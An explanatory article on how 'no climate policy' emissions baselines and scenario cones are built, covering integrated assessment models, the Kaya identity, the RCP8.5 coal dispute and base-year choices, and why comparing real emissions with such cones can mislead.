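# "No climate policy" emissions baselines: how they are built and why comparing real emissions with them can mislead

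## What is a "no climate policy" cone?

A "no climate policy" cone is a shaded band on a chart of future greenhouse gas emissions. It runs from the lowest to the highest of a chosen set of scenarios, all of which leave out climate policy after a stated year. The band widens with time because the scenarios diverge. It usually sits above other bands that show where emissions might go under governments' current policies or announced targets.

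A widely copied example is a chart in *CO₂ and Greenhouse Gas Emissions* by Our World in Data, a website that publishes research data for general readers. Its figures come from Climate Action Tracker, a project that assesses countries' climate policies and estimates how much global warming they imply. KidzSearch's *Greenhouse gas emission scenarios 01*, one of several copies of the chart's description, lists the labels of its five bands. The top band, for no climate policies, corresponds to 4.1 to 4.8°C of warming above pre-industrial temperatures by 2100. The next band is for current policies, at 2.5 to 2.9°C, and the third assumes that every country meets its pledges under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, at 2.1°C. The bottom two bands show emissions that would hold warming to 2°C and to 1.5°C.

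More than one edition is in circulation. WordDisk's *Greenhouse gas emission scenarios 01* (2019), another copy of the description, dates the image to December 2019 and its update to April 2022. An older text on the Czech site czwiki puts current policies at 3.1 to 3.7°C and the no-policy band at 4.1 to 4.8°C, the same no-policy range as in the newer edition. The gap between the two bands therefore grew only because the current-policies band moved down.

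### How to read the chart

The vertical axis shows emissions per year in billions of tonnes of CO2 equivalent, a unit that adds methane, nitrous oxide and other gases to carbon dioxide according to how strongly each warms the planet. Charts differ in the gases and sectors they count. On the left, a single line traces past emissions up to the year where the bands begin. Everything to the right of this join comes from a model or a calculation, including years that have since passed. In Climate Action Tracker's latest update the join falls in 2024, the last year for which the project has reported emissions, according to its *CAT Thermometer*. The Our World in Data chart uses policies and pledges as of April 2022, so 2023, 2024 and 2025 all lie on its projected side. Checking whether the world stayed below the cone in those years requires adding newer data to the chart.

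The edges of a band mark the highest and lowest scenarios that somebody chose to include. They are not an error bar, and the middle of the band is not the most likely level of emissions. Choices about which scenarios to include also shaped the 4.1 to 4.8°C band.

The lower bands also involve more modelling than their names suggest. Climate Action Tracker's *Global emissions and temperature* describes how its "current policies" band is built. The analysts start from their own studies of individual countries, which together accounted for 81% of global emissions in 2010, excluding land use. For the remaining countries they use either an outside estimate of the country's pledge or a "business-as-usual" path from another data set. These studies reach only to 2030 or 2050, depending on the scenario. To extend them to 2100, the analysts check where each of five world regions ranks within a large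 collection of published scenarios. If a region's emissions in 2030 are higher than in 70% of those scenarios, for example, they keep it at that rank in every later year. Then they sum the regions and add shipping, aviation and CO2 from land use. Most of the current-policies band therefore rests on the assumption that governments in 2080 will be trying about as hard as they are now.

Climate Action Tracker calculates the temperature labels last, by running each emissions path through MAGICC7, a simple climate model. Such models represent the planet's energy balance and carbon cycle with a few equations, and can quickly approximate the results of much larger models that simulate the atmosphere and oceans in detail. The analysts run MAGICC7 many times with different assumptions about how strongly the climate responds, and use the median as the label, so half the runs end up warmer. If countries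 meet their targets for 2030 and 2035 and their effort then stays at that level, the label is 2.6°C, with a 10% chance of 3.5°C or more. A range such as 2.5 to 2.9°C seems to reflect the difference between a low and a high emissions path, not the uncertainty about the climate's response.

Temperature labels can also change without a change in policy. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2025) lowered the current-policies figure from 2.7 to 2.6°C, largely because of a new method for extending China's emissions to 2100. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) returned it to 2.7°C, mostly because of updated historical data and refined projections. Climate Action Tracker's *Emissions Pathways*, updated in November 2026, has no no-policy band at the top. Its four scenarios are at 2.7, 2.6, 2.1 and 1.9°C.

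### Who makes the scenarios

Most long-range scenarios come from modelling groups that run integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system, land use and emissions in one computer program. Every six to seven years, climate modelling centres around the world run a shared selection of these scenarios through their climate models (Hausfather, 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, collects and vets scenarios that others have made (IPCC, *AR6 WGIII Annex 3*). The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, publishes energy scenarios every year. The secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) adds up countries' pledges. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) measures the gap between those pledges and the temperature goals in its annual *Emissions Gap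 Report*. Its summary of the 2026 edition puts 2025 emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent (reposted in Desdemona Despair, 2026, *UN Emissions Gap Report*). Climate Action Tracker, a joint project of the research organisations Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute, has published its assessments since 2009.

These producers' warming estimates differ even for current policies. Skeptical Science's *Exploring newly released estimates of current policy warming* (2025) compares that year's central estimates, which range from 2.4 to 2.9°C. The IEA produced two of them, 2.5 and 2.9°C, because it has two scenarios that differ in which policies they include.

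### Scenario, forecast, baseline, counterfactual

The IPCC's *Annex I* (2022), the glossary to its report on cutting emissions, defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on a consistent set of assumptions, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". POST, the UK Parliament's research office, says scenarios are meant to explore uncertainty and help people plan. A forecast, by contrast, is a claim about what will probably happen, so later events can prove it wrong.

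Journalists often miss the difference. A November 2025 Axios item, reposted by prorevnews (2025), shows three IEA scenarios and describes the highest, from 2014, as what the agency "was predicting would happen" with the policies then in place or under consideration. That wording makes a lower outcome look like the IEA's mistake, when the IEA had estimated what emissions would be if governments stopped at those policies, and governments have since added others.

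A baseline is a scenario against which other scenarios, or real emissions, are compared. The IPCC now prefers the term "reference scenario", which can include no policies at all, or those in place or planned at the time of the study. A no-policy baseline is therefore one kind among several. *The appropriate use of reference scenarios in mitigation analysis* (Grant, Hawkes and colleagues, 2020) criticises much of the literature for using "reference scenario", "baseline" and "counterfactual" interchangeably. It proposes reserving "baseline" for the no-policy kind, which would be tidier, but other writers use the word more broadly.

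A counterfactual is what would have happened otherwise, which can only be estimated. People start to treat a no-policy baseline as a counterfactual once the years it covers have passed. When a modelling team publishes one in 2015, its value for 2025 describes a hypothetical future. By 2026, people read the same number as what emissions in 2025 would have been without climate policy. That reading is correct only if the team also got everything else about the decade right, including the pandemic.

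"Business as usual" is the most ambiguous of these terms, because it has had at least three meanings. In its 2001 assessment, the IPCC used it for a future in which past trends continue and no policies change. The IPCC's *Baseline Scenario Concepts* contrasts this with an "efficient" baseline, in which markets work properly and emissions are lower, partly because energy subsidies can persist under business as usual. By 2022 the phrase meant no policies beyond those already in place. Grant and colleagues point out that others use it for a world with no climate policy at all.

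Official definitions also contain this confusion. The IPCC (2014) defined baseline scenarios as those with no policies beyond the ones in force, legislated or planned, but then said the term was interchangeable with "no policy scenario". UNEP's glossary entry *Baseline/reference* has the same wording. A scenario with today's policies matches one with no policies only if those policies have no effect.

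The choice between "no policy" and "business as usual" as a baseline changes how much a policy appears to achieve. The IPCC's 2001 chapter measures a policy's effect as baseline emissions minus emissions with the policy. If the same subtraction is applied to the warming labels on the Our World in Data chart, current policies avoid between 1.2 and 2.3°C of warming relative to the no-policy band. Relative to business as usual in the 2022 sense, they avoid none, by definition. Grant and colleagues argue that a no-policy baseline makes further cuts look more expensive than they are, because it includes the cost of steps governments have already taken. They also argue that a country whose target is a percentage below its own baseline can weaken the target by revising the baseline.

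### The inference from the cone

These charts can lead readers to conclude that policy worked because real emissions are below the cone. Some official statements and charts make similar claims. Our World in Data writes that current policies have already averted some future warming. SRM360's *The next ten years of emissions*, from a website about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, has a chart that labels three high scenarios "avoided emissions pathways". When Climate Action Tracker announced its 2025 update, it said the Paris Agreement works because its warming projection had fallen from 3.6°C in 2015 to around 2.6°C. In the same month, Stiell, the head of the UNFCCC, wrote to governments that "the emissions curve is being bent downwards" (quoted by the Pacific news association, PINA, 2025). He wrote that emissions in 2035 would be around 12% below their 2019 level, whereas projections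 from before the Paris Agreement had shown a rise of 20 to 48%.

None of these four compares observed emissions with a no-policy cone. Climate Action Tracker's 3.6°C was based on the policies that existed in 2015, so it already included some policy. Stiell's lower figure is a sum of promises for 2035, and a footnote to his letter describes the three scenarios behind his cone as having "either no or very moderate climate policies".

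Even in its plain form the inference has three steps, and each can fail separately:

1. The cone was right: it gave a sound picture of where emissions were heading without climate policy.
2. The cone and the line for real emissions measure the same thing.
3. Policy explains the gap between them.

The cone's accuracy depends on its assumptions about population, economic growth, fuels and technology. Zeke Hausfather writes on Skeptical Science that coal dominates the century in the high scenarios, while actual coal use has been roughly flat since 2013, and that there may never have been enough recoverable coal for the highest of them. If the scenario makers overestimated coal use from the start, part of the gap between the cone and real emissions comes from their error and would have appeared without any climate policy.

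The two charts above measure different things, so a line from one can't be plotted on the other. Stiell's percentages cover all greenhouse gases, with land use and forestry included. SRM360's chart shows only CO2 for the same three scenarios.

Even if the baseline was reasonable for its time and the emissions accounts match, emissions may have come in below it because of a recession, or because something became cheap. UNEP writes in its 2026 summary that there is evidence of real effects from climate policies, but the width of the gap may not measure those effects. The role of policy is especially hard to separate out for solar power. Grant and colleagues credit part of the fall in its cost to supportive policy, but some progress would have come anyway, and a country with no climate policy of its own can buy panels that another country's subsidies made cheap.

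## How does a model produce a baseline?

A modelling team turns a story about the coming century into a table of emissions. Many recent scenarios start from the same five stories, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which climate and energy researchers wrote jointly so that different groups' results would be comparable. Getting from a story to emissions figures takes a long series of assumptions, and small differences in those assumptions add up over 75 years.

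### From storyline to emissions

Riahi, van Vuuren and colleagues (2017), in *The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways*, describe the work in five steps. Expert teams first wrote storylines designed to cover worlds where it would be easy or hard to cut emissions, and easy or hard to cope with climate change.

| Pathway | Storyline | Energy supply in its baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Inequality falls and people use less energy and material | Renewables gain share |
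| SSP2, middle of the road | Trends continue much as before | Today's mostly fossil mix continues |
| SSP3, regional rivalry | Nationalism returns, growth is slow, population grows fast in poorer countries | Coal gains share |
| SSP4, inequality | A well-educated, connected minority pulls away from everyone else | Renewables and nuclear gain share |
| SSP5, fossil-fuelled development | Fast growth and energy-hungry lifestyles, with abundant fossil fuels | Coal gains share |

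Groups of five to ten specialists then turned each storyline into qualitative instructions for the modellers, describing how plentiful fossil fuels are, how quickly technology improves and how people's habits change.

The third step added numbers. Demographers projected each country's population from assumptions about births, deaths, migration and schooling. Schooling matters because women's education strongly affects how many children they have. The projected world population in 2100 is about 7 billion in SSP1 and SSP5, and 12.6 billion in SSP3. Three teams of economists projected GDP, and the group adopted one team's figures as the standard. In SSP5 the average income approaches $140,000 a year by 2100, in 2005 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. In SSP3 it stays around $20,000.

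Six modelling groups fed these figures into their integrated assessment models, which calculated energy use, land use and emissions for the baselines. The groups then repeated the runs with climate targets to see what meeting them would take. In the baselines, CO2 emissions in 2100 range from about 25 billion to more than 120 billion tonnes a year.

Researchers updated the population and income projections in 2024. According to Hausfather, SSP2 now has 9.9 billion people in 2100, a billion more than before. The update lowered GDP in SSP1 and SSP5, raised it slightly in SSP3 and SSP4, and left it almost unchanged in SSP2. Income per person in 2100 is now 10 to 25% lower in most of the pathways.

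### What the model calculates and what modellers set by hand

The highest of these baselines, for SSP5, came from REMIND-MAgPIE, a pair of linked models at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. REMIND covers the economy and energy, and MAgPIE covers farming and land. *Fossil-fueled development (SSP5)* (Kriegler, Bauer and colleagues, 2017) explains how the pair works.

REMIND divides the world into eleven regions. The model splits each region's growing economic output between consumption and investment. It solves the whole century at once, as if investors knew all future prices, an assumption economists call perfect foresight. Some other models, such as the American GCAM, solve one period at a time.

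Energy demand per person rises with income, though it levels off in the richest regions. According to IAMC's *REMIND* (2020), a documentation page from the association of integrated assessment modellers, the modellers also calibrate the baseline so that regions with the same income slowly come to use similar amounts of energy. By 2100 the world uses 1,170 exajoules (billion billion joules) a year in SSP5 and 470 in SSP1. These figures are for energy as it reaches users, after losses in power plants and refineries.

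The model then finds the cheapest way to meet that demand. For example, transport fuel in 2060 can come from crude oil, from coal that a chemical plant has turned into liquid, or from crops. If easily reached oil has run low, the next barrel costs more, and above some price liquid fuel from coal is cheaper. Power plants compete in the same way. Existing plants keep running for years after something cheaper appears, and expanding a technology very fast adds costs, so the mix changes gradually. New technologies get cheaper as the world builds more of them. Emitting CO2 costs nothing in a baseline, so coal's emissions don't make it more expensive to use.

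In the SSP5 baseline, oil production peaks around 2050 at twice the 2010 rate, and gas production peaks around 2070 at four times the 2010 rate. As both fuels become more expensive to extract, coal takes over much of the supply of electricity and liquid fuel. Kriegler and colleagues call this a coal "renaissance". The shift to coal is weaker in the GCAM model's version of the same storyline, because oil supply keeps growing in that model.

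MAgPIE models land use. The modellers set food demand in advance, based on population, income and diet, and the model finds the cheapest way to grow the food by raising yields, moving production or clearing new fields. In SSP5, cropland expands by about 300 million hectares between 2005 and 2100, and forests shrink by 220 million. Clearing land releases CO2, while livestock and fertiliser add methane and nitrous oxide. The two models exchange results, including prices for energy crops, until the results are consistent. A simple climate model then converts the emissions into warming.

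Much of what looks like a result is therefore an input. The modellers varied these settings, among others, between storylines:

| Setting in REMIND-MAgPIE | SSP1 | SSP2 | SSP5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy demand | Low | Medium | High |
| Oil, coal and gas resources | Low | Medium | High |
| Outlook for renewable energy | Favourable | Intermediate | Pessimistic |
| Fossil fuel taxes and subsidies | Restrictive | Intermediate | Supportive |
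| Livestock in diets | Low | Medium | High |

Even GDP, which REMIND calculates, is effectively an input to the baseline, because the modellers adjusted labour productivity until the model reproduced the economists' projection. In the SSP5 baseline, renewables reach a large scale only towards the end of the century because the storyline assumes that the public and governments do little to support them and that their costs fall slowly. This result therefore isn't evidence of how solar power would have developed without climate policy.

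Older models relied even more on preset trends. The IPCC's *The Role of Assumptions*, part of its 2001 assessment, explains that modellers usually entered technical progress as a fixed trend over time. One common parameter, autonomous energy efficiency improvement, makes the economy use a little less energy per dollar of output every year. Because mitigation policy could not speed up this trend, the models could overstate the cost of cutting emissions.

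### The Kaya identity

A short equation shows which assumptions matter most. The Kaya identity, which takes its name from the Japanese energy economist Yoichi Kaya, splits CO2 emissions from energy into four factors:

CO2 = population × (GDP ÷ population) × (energy ÷ GDP) × (CO2 ÷ energy)

Everything on the right-hand side cancels except CO2, so the equation is true by definition and does not explain what causes emissions. It is useful because it splits the question of how much CO2 the world will emit in 2100 into four more specific ones: how many people there will be, how rich they will be, how much energy each dollar of output will need (energy intensity), and how much CO2 each unit of energy will release (carbon intensity).

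Multiplying the factors is the same as adding their growth rates:

growth of CO2 = growth of population + growth of GDP per person + growth of energy per GDP + growth of CO2 per unit of energy

With continuous compounding the sum is exact, and emissions after *t* years are the starting level times *e* to the power of (growth rate × *t*). Suppose emissions start at 37 billion tonnes in 2025, a round figure close to the actual one, and consider two sets of assumptions, neither with any climate policy:

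| | Higher path | Lower path |
|---|---|---|
| Population, % a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| GDP per person, % a year | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Energy per GDP, % a year | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| CO2 per unit of energy, % a year | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| **CO2, % a year** | **1.6** | **0.8** |
| Emissions in 2035, billion tonnes | 43 | 40 |
| Emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | 123 | 67 |

On the higher path, emissions in 2100 are 37 × *e*^(0.016 × 75) = 37 × 3.32 = 123 billion tonnes. The lower path has the same population and the same gains in energy efficiency. Its income growth is half a point slower, at 1.9% instead of 2.4%, which reduces emissions in 2100 to 84 billion tonnes. The 0.3-point difference in the annual change in CO2 per unit of energy reduces them further, to 67 billion tonnes.

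An economist could defend either growth rate, so differences of this size can produce most of a cone. From the same starting point, growth of between roughly −0.5% and 1.6% a year gives the whole range of SSP baselines in 2100, from 25 to about 120 billion tonnes. The two paths are only 3 billion tonnes apart after ten years, so a decade of observed emissions is a weak test of which assumptions were right.

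The identity also shows why the 2024 update had less effect on SSP2 than one might expect from an extra billion people. If GDP is unchanged, lower income per person cancels out the larger population, so emissions change only if energy use or the fuel mix changes.

Modellers can't choose the four rates independently, though. Economies that grow fast replace their machines and buildings sooner, so their energy intensity usually falls faster. A modeller who assumes faster economic growth would normally assume a faster fall in energy intensity too.

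Detlef van Vuuren, who helped create both the SSPs and the scenarios before them, told Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario*, that very high emissions also require a particular combination of factors. Examples are a large population with heavy coal use, or rapid economic growth with heavy reliance on fossil fuels. Moderately high emissions can come about in many more ways, including high population with low growth or the reverse. He concluded that emissions somewhat below the top of the range are probably more likely, even though no single scenario at that level is more likely than one at the top.

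### Why do the scenarios return to coal?

The longest dispute about these inputs concerns coal. It centres on RCP8.5, a scenario climate scientists used widely in the 2010s, and its successor SSP5-8.5, which is based on the SSP5 baseline. The 8.5 is the extra energy, in watts per square metre, that greenhouse gases and other human influences would trap by 2100. According to Hausfather's 2019 article, coal use in these scenarios at the end of the century is about 6.5 times its level when the article was written.

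Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2017), in *Why do climate change scenarios return to coal?*, examined 200 baselines from 14 models that the IPCC had collected for its fifth assessment. World coal production was about 150 exajoules in 2016. By 2100 it reached 500 exajoules in the median baseline and 1,760 in the highest. Coal use per person had averaged 18 gigajoules a year since 1965. It had been roughly level since the 1920s, until China's expansion lifted it to 21. In 98% of the baselines, it then rose for an extended period. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argue that "business as usual" is a strange name for such a break with the past.

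They trace the break to a 1997 paper by the energy economist Hans-Holger Rogner. Geologists distinguish reserves, which companies can extract profitably with current technology, from resources, which are all other known or expected deposits. Reserves of oil and gas typically cover 20 to 50 years of production, and that figure had stayed fairly stable for decades because companies kept turning resources into reserves. Rogner inferred that a study of the whole century should count resources as well, since better technology would make them worth extracting. He assumed that extraction gets 1% cheaper every year, so a deposit that costs $40 per barrel of oil equivalent today would cost about $24 after fifty years.

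He also used the highest plausible estimates of the amounts in the ground and applied all the future savings at once. The resulting supply curve had no dates. It showed how much fuel the world could extract at each price as if the technology of later decades already existed. Several modelling groups based their own curves on this method. In GCAM's version, unconventional oil costing less than $45 a barrel would last 900 years at 2016 rates of use.

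For coal, the method made cheap supply almost unlimited. Coal became what modellers call a backstop, a fuel available at a roughly constant price however much the world uses, which caps the price of energy. When oil becomes expensive, a model with a coal backstop turns coal into liquid fuel on a huge scale. In 2017, that process supplied well under 1% of the world's liquid fuel. The assumptions about competing energy sources also favoured coal. In RCP8.5, the investment costs of coal keep falling all century, while solar, wind and nuclear power get no cost reductions from experience.

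Ritchie and Dowlatabadi object that nobody had tested the 1% figure against data when modellers adopted it. They found that Rogner's theory explains the running costs of oil and gas production since the 1970s quite well, but doesn't account for the rise in the oil industry's capital spending after the mid-1990s and doesn't fit coal at all. Estimates of recoverable coal have also fallen. In *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016) point out that twenty years earlier, reserves seemed enough to last 300 years or more, which made unlimited coal seem safe to assume.

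They also rework a study that had given RCP8.5 a 12% chance. That study treated every estimate of recoverable coal published between 1913 and 2008 as equally credible. Those estimates average 35,000 exajoules, whereas recent assessments range from 8,000 to 25,500. They argue that removing the outdated estimates lowers the probability almost to zero.

This is a strong case against the top of the cone. It is weaker against the whole cone, because modelling groups apply the method differently. The Dutch model IMAGE, for example, recalculates extraction costs in every period and counts only the savings that earlier extraction has produced. Cheap coal alone also does not produce the highest scenarios, which require high energy demand and expensive alternatives as well.

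The modellers concede part of this. Van Vuuren told Hausfather that RCP8.5 "was never meant to be a business-as-usual scenario" and that it represented the high end of published scenarios. Keywan Riahi, who led the paper describing RCP8.5, regretted not being clearer when he called it a high-emission business-as-usual scenario. Both defend its use for studying severe outcomes. Van Vuuren adds that lower human emissions could also cause warming on that scale if the climate is very sensitive or thawing tundra releases a lot of methane.

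In 2019, estimates of RCP8.5's likelihood also differed widely. Energy experts in one survey gave it a 5% chance among possible no-policy futures, while a study that the economist William Nordhaus co-wrote estimated a 35% chance that the world would exceed it by 2100.

By 2026 the modellers had abandoned SSP5-8.5, in which emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2100. The highest scenario in their new set for climate models reaches 55 billion. They now call the old levels implausible, citing cheaper renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends. On this account, the old high scenario was a reasonable worst case that the world has since moved away from, partly because of policy. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi think it was too high from the start. Both views could be partly true.

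### Decarbonisation that happens anyway

Ten years before the coal dispute peaked, Pielke, Wigley and Green (2008) made the opposite criticism in *Dangerous assumptions*. They argued that baselines assumed too much progress without climate policy and were therefore too low.

They compared the IPCC's baselines with a "frozen technology" case, in which the world meets its growing energy needs with 1990 technology for the whole century. On the higher path in the worked example above, energy per GDP falls by 0.9% a year and CO2 per unit of energy by 0.1%. Without those two declines, emissions would grow by 2.6% a year and reach 260 billion tonnes in 2100 instead of 123. The baseline therefore has less than half the emissions of the frozen-technology case in 2100, even though it includes no climate policy.

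For the median IPCC baseline, stabilising atmospheric CO2 at about 500 parts per million meant emitting 2,011 billion tonnes less carbon by 2100 than with frozen technology. The baseline already included 77% of that reduction, leaving 23% for climate policy. Across the scenarios, the share already included ranged from 57 to 96%. All the IPCC's scenarios had energy intensity falling between 2000 and 2010, and most had carbon intensity falling too. But both rose between 2000 and 2005, as China and India industrialised.

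Several researchers replied in letters to the journal *Nature*, which Nature Digest's *「危険な想定」の要約* (2008) printed in Japanese translation. The ecologist Christopher Field found the assumption neither hidden nor unreasonable, since energy intensity had improved steadily for decades before 2000. He agreed, however, that the break since then was important. Ottmar Edenhofer and three colleagues at the Potsdam Institute called frozen technology an improbable starting point. Over the previous thirty years energy intensity had fallen by 1.1% a year, they wrote, which was faster than the 0.6% in three-quarters of the scenarios the IPCC had assessed. Earlier slowdowns had given way to periods of faster progress. (Pielke, Wigley and Green had reported a fall of more than 1% a year in most of the IPCC's own scenarios from 2000, a different set, so the two sides were partly talking past each other.)

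Joseph Romm of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, raised a different objection. A scenario with no formal climate policy can still include energy-efficiency rules and support for low-carbon energy that governments adopt for other reasons. On this view, policy caused much of the decarbonisation that Pielke and his co-authors called spontaneous.

Van Vuuren and his fellow modellers also objected to judging century-long scenarios by a few years of data. In *Do recent emission trends imply higher emissions forever?*, van Vuuren and Riahi (2008) asked whether emissions since 2000 showed a reversal of the long-term trend. In *What do near-term observations tell us about long-term developments*, van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) used long historical records to show that short-term observations are very poor guides to long-term emissions.

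That is a fair defence, but it also means that a few years of flat emissions cannot prove the baselines too high, any more than five years of rising carbon intensity could prove them too low. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's evidence on coal use per person is less open to this objection because it covers nearly a century.

The frozen-technology case is useful for accounting but was not intended as a forecast. It shows that every baseline contains a judgement about how fast the economy would become cleaner by itself. Nobody can observe that rate directly, because the historical record already mixes market-driven improvements with the effects of fuel taxes, efficiency standards and research subsidies. A modeller who extends the past trend therefore includes some of the effects of those policies in the baseline.

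### Warming that does no damage

Most baselines also leave out how the warming they project would affect the economy and other drivers of emissions. Riahi and colleagues state that this is true of the SSP baselines and the vast majority of published scenarios. In the SSP5 baseline, for example, global output grows from $67 trillion in 2010 to $1,000 trillion in 2100 while the planet warms by about 5°C. The projection subtracts nothing for damage from heat, drought or rising seas.

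Grant and colleagues say such scenarios have limited realism and warn about how people use them. To estimate the cost of climate policy, an economist subtracts GDP in the policy scenario from GDP in the baseline. If the baseline includes no climate damage, the policy appears to have only costs, because the calculation omits the losses it would have prevented.

Leaving out climate damage probably makes projected emissions too high as well. If damage reduced income growth on the higher path by 0.2 percentage points a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, emissions in 2100 would be 106 billion tonnes instead of 123. Some responses to warming, such as running more air conditioners, would raise emissions, so the net effect depends on how much warming damages the economy. Estimates of that damage vary widely, which is one reason to be wary of adding a single figure for it.

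The modellers deliberately left out climate damage. Kriegler and colleagues describe the SSP5 baseline as a starting point for later studies of climate impacts, adaptation and policy, and they acknowledge that including impacts could change its emissions significantly. If the baseline already included climate damage, a study of how 4°C of warming would affect farming would count the same losses twice.

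Leaving out climate damage matters less than the disputes over coal and technology when a chart compares the cone with emissions so far. Damage grows with warming, so the omission distorts the far end of the cone much more than its first ten or twenty years.

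## What does "no policy" mean in a baseline?

To leave climate policy out of a baseline, a modeller has to decide when policy stops and which laws count as climate policy, whereas leaving out climate damage only means skipping one calculation. Governments were taxing fuel and subsidising wind turbines long before the Paris Agreement, and many of those laws are still in force. Modellers have handled the date in at least five ways.

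| Policy assumption | What the modeller does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No climate policy ever | Rewrites the past as well as the future | Rare, because models start from observed data |
| Policy up to a base year, none after | Keeps the equipment and prices that earlier policy produced | The SSP baselines |
| Policies frozen at today's | Keeps existing laws and adds none | IEA Current Policies Scenario |
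| Stated plans included | Adds measures that governments have drafted or set out in official strategies | IEA Stated Policies Scenario |
| Pledges met | Assumes countries reach their targets, with or without laws to get there | IEA Announced Pledges Scenario |

Grant and colleagues define a no-policy baseline as one that assumes no climate policy after the base year. It still includes the effects of climate and energy policy up to that year on which technologies have been built and what they cost.

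Even this definition is ambiguous, because "no climate policy after 2010" could mean that governments pass no new laws or that the old ones lapse. Since 2005, the EU has made power companies hold a permit for each tonne of CO2 they emit. A modeller who sets the price of emissions to zero everywhere, as in the SSP5 baseline, removes that scheme. No-policy baselines can therefore differ most from reality in places with well-developed climate policy, and Grant and colleagues name the EU as an example. They also cite a 2017 survey that counted more than 1,200 climate laws and policies worldwide.

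### One word for several assumptions

The IPCC has used "baseline" for several of these assumptions, and not only in its contradictory 2014 definition. The IPCC (2007) estimated how far the world could cut emissions relative to three baselines. Two of them, B2 and A1B, came from a set of scenarios that excluded climate policy. The third, the IEA's 2004 outlook, included laws that governments had already passed.

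The difference in policy assumptions had little visible effect on the projections. B2 and the IEA's outlook had similar population, GDP, energy use and emissions. A1B, which assumed faster economic growth, had much higher emissions outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2004 there was little climate policy to include, so assumptions about growth mattered more. The gap between the definitions widened as countries passed more laws.

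The meaning of "baseline" still varies between papers. *Emulating an Integrated Assessment Model to Project Long-Term Emissions* (2026) uses "baseline scenario" for a model run that includes only current policies. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) describes baseline emissions as "an evolving standard" that shifts as governments introduce new policies, so each new law lowers the next baseline.

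According to the United Nations' *The Emissions Gap Report 2015* (2015), the term "business as usual" fell out of favour because the idea is hard to make sense of over a whole century. Grant and colleagues want modellers to stop using it because every possible future involves major disruption, either from climate policy or from climate change. The IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) gives a more practical reason. Where new technologies are already spreading quickly, business as usual would mean that they keep spreading, perhaps faster, but many readers would take the phrase to mean the opposite.

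### Why past policy can't be subtracted

Solar power shows why a modeller can't simply remove the effects of past policy. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in the 1990s, and from 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity. These schemes created demand for panels that could not yet compete with coal. Manufacturers cut their costs as they grew, and Chinese companies, with state support, then built factories on a scale that pushed prices down much further. A baseline that starts from 2020 prices therefore includes the effects of these policies, even if it sets subsidies to zero from 2021.

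To remove the effect of policy, the modeller would have to know what panels would have cost in 2020 if none of these governments had acted, which nobody can observe.

Subtracting the policies one at a time doesn't work either, because each made the others more effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a panel costs $100 without any support, $80 with only the German subsidies, $85 with only the Chinese investment and $40 with both. Taking away the Chinese investment raises the price by $40, and taking away the German subsidies raises it by $45. These effects add up to $85, but the two policies together lowered the price by only $60. Any division of the $60 between the two countries depends on a convention.

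### Moving the base year from 2010 to 2020

A simplified example shows how much the base year can matter. Suppose the world's annual electricity demand grows by 5,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) from 2010 to 2020 and by another 10,000 TWh from 2020 to 2040. For comparison, actual generation in 2020 was about 27,000 TWh. Coal power costs $60 per megawatt-hour throughout and emits one tonne of CO2 per megawatt-hour, so 1,000 TWh emits a billion tonnes. Solar power costs $300 per megawatt-hour in 2010.

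The first modeller uses 2010 as the base year and assumes no climate policy afterwards. Because solar power costs five times as much as coal, nobody buys it. In this model, solar gets cheaper only as the world builds more of it, so it stays expensive and coal meets all the growth in demand.

Meanwhile, governments do subsidise solar. By 2020 it meets 1,500 TWh of the new demand, and its cost has fallen to $50. A second modeller starts from 2020, again assuming no climate policy afterwards. Solar is cheaper than coal while the sun shines, so it meets 40% of the growth in demand after 2020 without subsidy.

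| | Base year 2010 | Base year 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| New demand met by coal, 2010 to 2020 (TWh a year) | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| New demand met by coal, 2020 to 2040 (TWh a year) | 10,000 | 6,000 |
| **Extra CO2 in 2040 compared with 2010 (billion tonnes a year)** | **15** | **9.5** |

Both runs are "no policy" baselines, but emissions in 2040 are 5.5 billion tonnes lower in the second. Solar plants built before 2020 account for 1.5 billion tonnes of the difference, and the lower price of solar accounts for the other 4 billion.

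The base year also changes how much policy seems to achieve. If governments keep supporting solar after 2020 and solar takes 70% of the later growth, extra emissions in 2040 are 6.5 billion tonnes. That is 3 billion tonnes a year below the 2020 baseline, which measures the effect of policies since 2020, and 8.5 billion below the 2010 baseline, which measures the effect of policies since 2010. Neither figure is meaningful unless the chart states the base year.

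The larger figure also depends on the first modeller having been right about solar. If panels would have become competitive by 2030 without subsidies, the 2010 baseline was too high and 8.5 billion tonnes overstates the effect of policy. Grant and colleagues note that critics have faulted modellers for underestimating how fast solar panels and electric vehicles get cheaper. When a newer baseline is lower than an older one, part of the drop may come from policies the newer one already includes and part from correcting a mistake, and a chart of the two baselines doesn't show how much is due to each.

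### Which laws count as climate policy?

Governments also cut emissions for reasons unrelated to the climate. In 2026, war in the Middle East disrupted oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and importing countries sought to use less of both. The IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) lists some of their responses: new plans for clean electricity in Indonesia, Korea and Thailand, support for electric transport in the EU, and more biofuel in Brazil. Evans (2026), in the Carbon Brief article *IEA*, reports that many countries now treat electrification as an energy-security strategy.

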